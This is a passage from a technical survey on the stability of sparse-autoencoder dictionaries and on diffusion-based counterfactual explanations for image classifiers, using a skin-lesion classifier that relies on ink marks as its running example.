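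Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the language model GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 per cent in no more than 5 per cent. The unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions. They mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments, whereas the stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

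The unstable features differed between runs, but together they spanned much the same part of the space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data made from 100 known directions. Eighty were spread across a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Nearly every run found the 80, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two directions that aren't parallel can describe a plane, so each run could find a different pair. Similarly, two runs on photographs of faces might find the same region of latent space for hair, but one might divide it into colour and length while the other used two mixtures of them.

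A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable descriptions either. Suppose a dictionary has directions for roughness, ink and an equal mixture of the two, and a description may use up to two of them. A lesion at (2, 2) is then either 2 units of roughness and 2 of ink, or 2.8 units of the mixture. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition that prevents this. If a description may use up to m directions, the smallest linearly dependent set of directions must contain more than 2m. Here that set contains three, so descriptions are unique if they may use one direction but not if they may use two.

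There are fewer results for images, and they vary more. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. With a standard sparse autoencoder, paired directions had an average similarity of 0.84, but only 52 per cent of the features that either dictionary used for the same image patch were used by both. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports an average similarity of around 0.5 with the same vision network. Nelson and colleagues found that stability depends heavily on training details, so neither figure is a fixed property of the images.

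*Archetypal SAE* also proposes a remedy, which is to build each direction from typical examples that k-means finds in the data. Its dictionaries agreed much better across runs, but Brzozowski and Chung found that every run had started from the same k-means centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training and merely stayed similar. When Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary sparse autoencoder the same starting centres, its dictionaries ended up only 0.07 apart, compared with 0.24 for the proposed remedy and 0.43 for ordinary random starts. When they tested the remedy on a language model from random weights, its dictionaries converged more slowly than ordinary ones. Clusters of latent codes could look stable for the same reason if k-means always started from the same centres.

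### What the theorem leaves open

Locatello and colleagues accept that a method may find meaningful factors in practice, because their theorem covers arbitrary generative models, whereas real images come from processes with particular structure. They conclude that a method must make assumptions that favour some solutions and suit the data. Such assumptions may be built into the network. To use the swirled latent space, for example, a decoder would have to learn a rotation that changes with distance from the origin, and training may well find a simpler solution first.

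Some evidence suggests that trained networks contain structure of this kind. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and almost no features reappeared reliably. The stable features of the trained model must therefore come from what it learned. Automatic descriptions would not have shown the difference, because features of the random network also received high scores.

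Nelson and colleagues specify assumptions under which sparse dictionaries are nearly unique, though training isn't guaranteed to find them. Reconstruction must be accurate, directions used together must not overlap too much, and the data must contain varied enough combinations of concepts. The researchers designed two sparse autoencoders to meet these conditions more closely. On artificial data, one of them used almost exactly the same features in every run. On DINOv2, it had the lowest reconstruction error, but the overlap between two runs' features fell to 36 per cent, while the other autoencoder raised it from 52 to 59 per cent.

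A small amount of supervision can supply the missing information without a full list of named concepts. Locatello and colleagues suggest using images known to share a property, the order of frames in a video, or interaction with the objects in the images. For lesions, a clinic could photograph the same patch of skin before and after wiping off the ink. The difference between the two photographs' latent codes gives the ink direction, even if the latent space has been rotated. If the direction varies across the space, pairs from different parts of it would show how. But the clinic would have to suspect that ink matters before taking the photographs, just as it would before naming ink as a concept.

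The strongest reply is that a group can be useful without being unique. Pose and hair colour are both real properties of the four faces, and a developer can learn from either. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a network's activity, rather than a complete list of what the network uses. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physical equations, reports that different seeds produced different but equally valid dictionaries. By its measure, though, causal effects stayed about equally localised when the researchers retrained the networks.

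This reply is enough for a developer who wants to identify a group of lesions on which the classifier fails. It doesn't justify claiming that a class has exactly two modes, or that ink is not one of them, because another seed, scale or number of clusters might lead to a different conclusion. DifCluE needs to justify such claims because it aims to cover every mode in a class.

### A test for one dataset

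A research team could settle most of this by experiment for a particular collection of lesions. They would train the autoencoder perhaps ten times, starting from new random weights each time, and cluster each set of codes using several scales, starting centres and values of k. They could then compare how the runs group the same held-out photographs, using a measure such as the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. For example, if pose and hair colour are independent, a large set of faces grouped by pose in one run and by hair colour in the next would score about 0.

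K-means will cut a long, continuous cloud of codes across its length every time, so agreement between runs wouldn't prove that there are gaps between the groups. The team should also cluster artificial codes drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. If the real clusters are no better separated than the artificial ones, there is no evidence of separate modes.

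Dermatologists would then look at ten lesions from each of two groups and sort new lesions between them, without knowing how the team had made the groups. Some pairs should be random halves of the same class, where any score above 50 per cent would be luck. This would show whether people can recognise the groups or only give them plausible names.

Finally, the team could add realistic pen marks to 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent of the clean photographs in separate copies of the dataset. If the method finds the marks at 5 per cent but not at 2, the lack of an ink cluster in the original data would be evidence only against fairly common pen marks, and wouldn't rule out a fault that affects one lesion in a hundred.

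If the same groups appear in every run and dermatologists can recognise them, the team can reasonably treat them as real kinds of lesion. Groups that appear in every run but mean nothing to dermatologists may reflect the camera or the hospital, so the team should check the camera and hospital records before dismissing them. If the groups are recognisable but change from run to run, each grouping is a legitimate way to divide the class, and the team chooses how many groups to use.

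## Whether varied images reveal what the classifier relies on

A group of lesions can be stable and medically meaningful yet unrelated to the classifier's decisions. Dermatologists might agree that a cluster contains unusually large lesions, but if the classifier relies on ink, lesion size would not affect its output. A counterfactual that enlarges a lesion would then show how the class varies, not what the classifier relies on. The risk of confusing the two depends largely on when the method uses the classifier.

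### The classifier's role in each approach

| Role of the classifier | Methods | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to train the generator | Progressive Exaggeration, DISSECT, StylEx | The generator also learns properties that merely accompany a cue |
| Guides the search for an edit | DiVE, DiME, SCE | The edit exploits a quirk of the classifier |
| Tests edits along fixed directions or paths | DiDAE, LAPACE | None of the directions matches the cue |
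| None | DifCluE, C-VCE, CausalDiffAE | The classifier ignores the change |

Some methods fit more than one row. StylEx also uses the classifier to choose among its directions, and LAPACE's generative model learns from the classifier's predictions.

A search keeps an edit because it flips the decision, so a high flip rate mainly shows that the optimiser worked. DifCluE's edits are not optimised against a classifier, so they don't by themselves show what it relies on, but they are also unlikely to exploit its quirks. Running them through the classifier is therefore a fair test. If adding ink flips the decision on 400 of 1,000 benign lesions and enlarging the lesion flips only three, the developer learns that ink matters and that size hardly does, at least over the range tested. A search would have discarded the failed enlargements, and with them the evidence about size.

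The experiment works only if each edit changes one property. If an edit adds ink and also darkens the skin, a flip in the classifier's decision shows only that the two changes together were enough. DiDAE's verified flips have the same limit. They confirm that a direction moved the right way and changed the decision, but not that everything else in the picture stayed the same.

### Realistic pictures with adversarial changes

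A decoder offers little protection against adversarial noise if it can produce almost any image. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* describes LDCE, a method that compresses images with an autoencoder before a diffusion model processes them. When the researchers followed the classifier's gradient directly in the autoencoder's latent space, they got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. The autoencoder is meant to reproduce images so closely that people can't see the difference, so it can probably also reproduce the subtle patterns that fool a classifier. Running a diffusion model on the same latent codes gave more meaningful changes.

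LDCE also filters the classifier's gradient. Its diffusion model can predict the noise in an image with or without being told the target class, and the difference between the two predictions, ε_c − ε_uc, shows how the model would make the image more typical of that class. For each small patch i of the latent code, LDCE measures the angle αᵢ between this difference and the classifier's gradient gᵢ. It then uses

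gᵢ if αᵢ ≤ γ, and 0 otherwise,

where γ is a fixed threshold. The classifier can therefore change a patch only in roughly the direction that the diffusion model would also choose.

On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, LDCE without the filter flipped 98.4 per cent of decisions, with an FID of 21.7. With the filter and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet classes, it flipped 83.1 per cent, with an FID of 14.0. Many of the lost flips may have been adversarial, but the filter could also remove real evidence of a fault. If the diffusion model doesn't associate ink with malignancy, it is unlikely to add ink when generating a malignant lesion. The classifier's gradient towards ink would then probably fail the filter's test, and LDCE would produce a convincing jagged border instead, which would make the pictures look better but hide the classifier's mistake.

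Real photographs can be used to check a generated explanation. The researchers used LDCE to edit photographs that an ImageNet classifier had mislabelled until the classifier labelled them correctly. For young bald eagles, the edits added the white head that the birds develop only as adults. To test this explanation, the researchers collected 50 photographs from the internet, and the classifier got 88 per cent of them wrong. Similar tests gave error rates of 74 per cent for painted wooden spoons, which the classifier could mistake for maracas, and 48 per cent for closed-toe sandals, which it could mistake for running shoes.

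They retrained the classifier's last layer on half of these photographs and tested it on the other half, where the error rates fell by 40, 32 and 16 per cent. If these are percentage points and each test used 25 photographs, the classifier got ten, eight and four more right. The error rates would be stronger evidence with a comparison group, such as internet photographs of adult eagles, because a classifier may do worse on unfamiliar photographs in general. Even so, a fault that appears in real photographs can't be an artefact of the generator.

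### Class-related and residual information

An edit can be realistic and visible and still change the wrong things. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, write the latent code of an image as

z = m(c, r),

where c is the class-related information, r is the residual information, and m combines them. For a handwritten digit, c says which digit it is and r describes the handwriting. A good counterfactual would change c and keep r.

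The paper compares two families of methods. One searches the latent space of an already trained generator, where c and r are mixed, so turning an 8 into a 6 may also change the handwriting. The search can also stall before it reaches the target class if the gradient becomes too small to follow. The other family trains the generator with the classifier's output as a separate input. Changing that input replaces c and keeps r, but there is no continuous path from one class to another.

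LeapFactual tries to get the advantages of both. It trains a network to move latent codes along a flow, a continuous path that can run in either direction. The method first moves a code one way with its current class as input, which removes the class-related information, and then moves it back with the target class as input, which adds the new class's information. By taking only a fraction of each step, it blends the two classes gradually and can stop as soon as the classifier changes its decision.

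On handwritten digits, LeapFactual changed the digit more reliably than a latent-space search did and disturbed the handwriting less. The intended label was received by 98.7 per cent of LeapFactual's counterfactuals, compared with 82.8 per cent for the search and 94.2 per cent for a generator that used the classifier's output. The average error in stroke thickness was about 8 per cent for LeapFactual, 17 per cent for the search and 9 per cent for the generator.

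However, a property can be class-related without being used by the classifier. The network learns what the images assigned to each class look like, including properties that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier relies only on ink. It labels 100 lesions malignant, all inked and 80 jagged, and another 100 benign, none inked and 10 jagged. Jagged borders are much more common in the first group, so a network trained on these groups would tend to add a jagged border along with the ink. The picture would then wrongly suggest that the classifier used the border.

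Training that uses the classifier's gradient, as DISSECT's does, pushes the generator to add ink but not the border. The generator may still add the border if it has learned to draw the two together.

### The classifier's boundary and the true one

Cao and colleagues also distinguish the boundary a classifier has learned from the true boundary between the classes. A search for a counterfactual usually stops just past the learned boundary, where a digit classified as a 6 may lack the features of a real 6. They consider such counterfactuals uninformative and potentially misleading, so LeapFactual has a second version that keeps adding information about the target class after the decision flips, and they call its results "reliable".

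They tested both versions on photographs of galaxies in ten classes. First they trained a weak classifier on 20 per cent of the data. They then generated a counterfactual of each training image for every other class, labelled each counterfactual with its target class, and added some or all of them to the training data. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
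|---|---|
| 20% of the photographs | 81.1 |
| With 10% of the standard counterfactuals | 79.8 |
| With all the standard counterfactuals | 79.7 |
| With 10% of the reliable counterfactuals | 81.6 |
| With all the reliable counterfactuals | 82.4 |
| 100% of the photographs | 85.3 |

The standard counterfactuals made the classifier worse, probably because many of them had crossed its decision boundary but still belonged to their original class. Such images can still explain the classifier, even though the target class is a bad training label for them. In the lesion example, the classifier outputs "malignant" when roughness and ink add up to more than 2. Suppose that a lesion is actually malignant only if its roughness exceeds 3, whatever the ink. A counterfactual with roughness 0 and ink 2.1 exposes the fault because it is still benign and the classifier outputs "malignant". A reliable counterfactual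 would have to become truly malignant and might end at roughness 3.1 and ink 2.1. That roughness would be enough for the classifier to output "malignant" without any ink, so the image wouldn't show that the ink alone was enough too.

So the standard version is better for finding a fault, if its edits aren't adversarial, and the reliable version is better for showing what the other class looks like. The picture at (0, 2.1) might even help to repair the classifier if a developer added it to the training data with the right label, "benign". Cao and colleagues' procedure would label it "malignant".

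### What the generator cannot draw

None of this helps if the generator never learned to draw the relevant mode, as with the generator that could draw only healthy retinas. The LDCE paper acknowledges a similar risk with general-purpose diffusion models, which may do poorly in specialised fields such as medicine, and notes that social biases in such a model could carry over into the counterfactuals and make them misleading.

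Rodríguez and colleagues showed that a generator doesn't always need to have been trained on the kind of image the classifier classifies. They trained DiVE's VAE on pictures of 32 letters and used it to explain a classifier for 16 others. They had biased this classifier by giving each of the 16 letters its own set of similar-looking fonts. DiVE could still find changes that fooled the classifier but not the oracle, a second network they used to judge the true class.

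This is encouraging, but new letters have a lot in common with familiar ones, including strokes, curves and thickness. If a generator is trained only on clean skin, its training images contain nothing much like a pen mark. The letter experiment therefore supports using a generator on new combinations of familiar features, but provides little evidence about entirely new features.

A developer can test for this problem before making any counterfactuals by encoding and decoding real photographs and comparing the classifier's scores. If a photograph of an inked lesion scores 0.9 and its reconstruction scores 0.3, the generator has lost something that the classifier uses. StylEx builds this comparison into its training, but the test needs only one pass through any autoencoder and the classifier. The test can't detect the loss of a feature that the test photographs don't contain. Even when the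 reconstruction keeps a feature, a search may miss it, especially if a diffusion autoencoder stores it in the noise code.

### A gender bias of known size

To see whether counterfactuals show how strongly a classifier relies on a feature, researchers need a bias they can measure independently. Rodríguez and colleagues repeated Singla and colleagues' experiment with a smile classifier trained on faces in which the men smiled and the women didn't. They used the oracle to count how often a counterfactual changed the person's gender, and compared DiVE with Progressive Exaggeration and xGEM+. They also trained a second classifier on balanced data.

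The comparison requires a measure of each classifier's real bias, called the ground truth. This is based on the difference in the classifier's accuracy between men and women. If a classifier recognised 95 per cent of men's smiles and 20 per cent of women's, for example, the gap would be 0.75. The other figures in the table are the shares of counterfactuals that changed gender.

| Classifier and target | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE | Accuracy gap |
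|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, "smiling" | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Biased, "not smiling" | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Balanced, "smiling" | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Balanced, "not smiling" | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

For the biased classifier, DiVE's shares of 0.22 and 0.36 are far below the gaps of 0.75 and 0.67. The two columns measure different things, so their ratios don't show that DiVE found 29 and 54 per cent of the bias. Suppose the classifier calls a smiling woman "not smiling". A counterfactual could flip the decision by making her look like a man or by widening her smile. If a wider smile always worked, no counterfactual would need to change anyone's gender, however large the gap in accuracy. DiVE's proximity loss also discourages changes of gender, because they alter much of the face.

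The balanced classifier is a better baseline. Its accuracy hardly differs between men and women, but DiVE still changed the gender in 10 per cent of its counterfactuals for "smiling" and 7 per cent for "not smiling". Some of these changes presumably come from the generator, which may not completely separate smiles from gender. Subtracting these rates from those for the biased classifier leaves 12 and 29 percentage points. The corresponding differences are 5 and 27 points for Progressive Exaggeration, and 16 and 18 for xGEM+. All three methods detect the bias, but none reliably estimates its size, and their ranking by these differences depends on the target.

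DiVE has an advantage in this test because its generator, unlike Progressive Exaggeration's, was not trained on the biased selection of photographs. The difference DiVE shows between the two classifiers is therefore more likely to come from the classifiers themselves.

A developer who looked only at what DiVE changed in each image would miss part of the classifier's bias. For the biased classifier, the oracle classified 89 per cent of DiVE's "smiling" counterfactuals as male, compared with 42 per cent for the balanced one. But only 22 per cent of the biased classifier's counterfactuals had changed gender, so most of the men must have been men in the original photographs. Rodríguez and colleagues counted only successful flips, and men were apparently easier to flip to "smiling". Recording which images a method fails to flip would reveal this part of the bias.

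### What variety scores miss

DiVE's test at least measured an attribute known to matter. Scores for variety usually don't measure such an attribute, as DISSECT's baselines show. Ghandeharioun and colleagues adapted five kinds of VAE to receive the classifier's signal during training, and tested them on the 3D Shapes task, where the right answer is "yes" if the object is red or the floor is cyan.

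| Method | Distinctness accuracy (%) | Intended decision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| DIP-VAE | 97.2 | 52.3 |
| β-VAE | 90.7 | 50.0 |
| VAE | 86.3 | 50.0 |
| Annealed VAE | 34.0 | 50.0 |
| DISSECT | 100.0 | 98.7 |

The β-TCVAE matches DISSECT's perfect distinctness, but none of its images that were meant to get a "yes" from the classifier got one. A second classifier could tell the routes apart every time, but their differences didn't change the explained classifier's decision. All five VAEs were trained with the explained classifier's signal and none learned to change its decisions reliably, so including the classifier in training isn't enough.

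A flip rate would catch this failure, but not one in which every counterfactual flips for the same reason. Suppose an edit is a list of changes in ink, skin tone and background brightness. One counterfactual changes the first two, (1, 1, 0), and another changes the first and third, (1, 0, 1). The diversity score used for SCE is

1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) = 1 − 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5,

or 50 on the scale that Bender and colleagues use. If the classifier relies only on ink, the shared change causes both flips and the second counterfactual adds nothing.

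Making the irrelevant changes larger improves the diversity score. With (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), the cosine falls to 1/5 and the diversity rises to 80, higher than any of SCE's scores for faces. SCE limits this problem by keeping its edits small, but the score alone doesn't show whether the images reveal a second reason for the decision or just larger irrelevant changes.

One remedy is to undo the changes one at a time. Removing the ink from either counterfactual would restore the original decision, but undoing the change in skin tone or brightness would not. Both flips therefore depend on ink, and a score based only on the necessary changes would be zero. If an edit contains two changes that are each sufficient to flip the decision, undoing either one leaves it flipped, so neither looks necessary. The developer then also has to try each change alone. Testing changes separately is practical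 for a method with separate directions, such as DiDAE, but harder for a search that returns only a finished image.

Bender and colleagues' measure comes closer to testing what the classifier relies on. In datasets with two known features, they identify the dominant one, then compare how often the counterfactuals change it with how often it dominates. A score of 100 means the two rates match. On the synthetic squares, SCE scored 103.9, ACE 36.7 and DiME 0.0, so DiME's counterfactuals never changed the dominant feature. Because the measure requires known features, it can be used to compare methods in an experiment, but a developer can't use it to check whether the counterfactuals for a new classifier are right.

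Varied counterfactuals can also miss the features that another explanation ranks highest. In *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues (2024) used four algorithms to produce five counterfactuals per case for income and credit data. They compared the changes with SHAP, which assigns each feature a share of the prediction by averaging its contribution over many combinations of features. The features SHAP ranked highest did not consistently match those the counterfactuals changed.

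This disagreement suggests that neither five varied counterfactuals nor a SHAP ranking gives a complete list of what the model uses, though the comparison used only two cases from each dataset, the most typical and the most unusual. It doesn't show that the counterfactuals are wrong. A low income might contribute most to a refusal, but if even a large rise in income wouldn't reverse the refusal, the algorithms have to change something else.

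### Repairing a classifier with a simulated user

If counterfactuals correctly show a classifier's fault, someone should be able to use them to fix it. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) turns this idea into a procedure called CFKD, in which an expert looks at counterfactuals and corrects the classifier. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really responding to people's body language.) *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes the procedure in more detail:

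1. Generate counterfactuals for the training images.
2. Ask a teacher whether each edit changed the feature that really determines the class.
3. If it did, label the new image with the target class. If it changed only something irrelevant, keep the original label.
4. Add the labelled images to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat.

The teacher can be a person, but Bender and colleagues used a program with access to the correct answers when they tested SCE. They started with classifiers that had learned a known spurious attribute and measured accuracy on test images without the misleading correlation. In one dataset, a mark like a copyright tag appeared mostly beside smiling faces. In the images of squares, the brightness of the background was correlated with the brightness of the small square that determined the class. All the cancerous tissue samples came from one hospital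 and all the healthy ones from another.

The table gives the Gain, the share of the original errors that the repair removed. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME, and ResNet-18 and ViT-16B are two kinds of classifier.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 37.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 |
| Smile with tag, ViT-16B | 16.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 30.9 |
| Squares | 0.0 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 93.4 |
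| Tissue samples | 7.0 | −3.8 | 16.3 | 22.0 |

SCE has the highest Gain in all four tasks, though on tissue samples it removed less than a quarter of the errors. DiME's result for the tag and ResNet-18 shows why this test is more informative than a flip rate. DiME flipped 88.5 per cent of the decisions, but only 12.4 per cent of those flips also worked on a second network, and the repair removed only 3 per cent of the errors. Gain can also be low because a method flips too few decisions. ACE flipped only 3.4 per cent of the squares, so the teacher had very little to work with.

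Bender and colleagues describe the test as a simulation of a human study, with the advantage that other researchers can reproduce it exactly. They also argue that it gives higher scores to explanations that improve the classifier, whereas people may prefer explanations that confirm what they already expect. But the test replaces people with a program that has the right answers, so it can't show whether people would understand the pictures. The program could label an image correctly after a change too faint for anyone to see, and fatigue wouldn't affect its labels after a thousand images. A high Gain shows that the counterfactuals contain useful information, which is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

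Bender and colleagues switched off the parts of SCE one at a time on the squares to see which ones matter. The third column is the share of successful flips that also worked on the second network.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate (%) | Also flips the second network (%) | Diversity | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| Without the lock on earlier changes | 98.0 | 89.0 | 7.4 | 89.9 |
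| Without the limits on the size of edits | 100.0 | 93.6 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| Without the smoothed surrogate | 2.0 | 50.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |

Replacing the lock with random variation cut diversity from 95.5 to 7.4 but reduced the Gain only from 93.4 to 89.9. Removing the diffusion model preserved most of the diversity but cut the Gain by almost two thirds. In this experiment, diversity therefore mattered much less to the Gain than making small, realistic changes to the images.

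The lock may still be worth having. The Gain of 93.4 per cent with the lock leaves 6.6 per cent of the original errors, while the 89.9 per cent without it leaves 10.1 per cent, about one and a half times as many. The squares are also a weak test of the lock because they have only one spurious attribute, so once one counterfactual has changed the background, a second has no other fault to reveal. A classifier that relied on ink, a ruler beside the lesion and the colour of the lighting would be a better test, particularly if one of these cues were much stronger than the others.

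Repair also uses counterfactuals from the whole dataset. Even with one counterfactual per image, a teacher can see that the classifier relies on both the jagged border and the ink, because the nearest counterfactual changes the border for some lesions and the ink for others. Several counterfactuals per image matter most when the same cue is the easiest to change in nearly every image, since a single counterfactual would then rarely show the other cues.

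### Whether people learn more from several

The main argument for showing people several counterfactuals is that they will notice faults in the classifier that they would miss with only one. Testing this requires showing one counterfactual to some people and several to others, then comparing what the two groups learn about the classifier. The papers that introduced DiVE, DISSECT and SCE all argue for variety, but none of them reports such an experiment.

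In Rodríguez and colleagues' study, 20 participants looked at one counterfactual at a time and said whether an attribute was present. Participants in the StylEx study could recognise and describe individual changes, but this doesn't show that seeing more of them would help. Ghandeharioun and colleagues mention an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which pathologists worked faster with a tool that gradually strengthened a concept than with examples alone. This result supports showing a change gradually, but the experiment didn't compare one kind of change with several.

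They also cite research in education, knowledge discovery and advice to people after an unfavourable decision, where people strongly prefer several explanations. But people can prefer several explanations without understanding more as a result, and explanations can also serve different purposes. Someone whose loan application has failed benefits from a choice of remedies even if they learn nothing more about the model. A developer looking for a fault has to combine the images into a correct account of the classifier, and Kirilenko and colleagues' warning about overload applies directly to that task.

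A useful experiment would plant two faults in a melanoma classifier, such as a strong reliance on ink and a weaker reliance on lighting. One group would see a single counterfactual for each lesion. A second would see three that all add ink in slightly different ways, and a third would see three that change different things. The second group is needed because extra pictures might help simply by making the same change easier to notice. Everyone would have the same total time to study the pictures, and would then predict the classifier's decisions for new lesions in which ink and lighting favor different answers.

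Each group should also see counterfactuals for a classifier without the faults. If people who see more pictures report more faults in this classifier too, variety has made them more suspicious without making them more accurate. The researchers should also vary the number of lesions, since one counterfactual for each of 20 well-chosen lesions could teach people as much as three for each of seven lesions.
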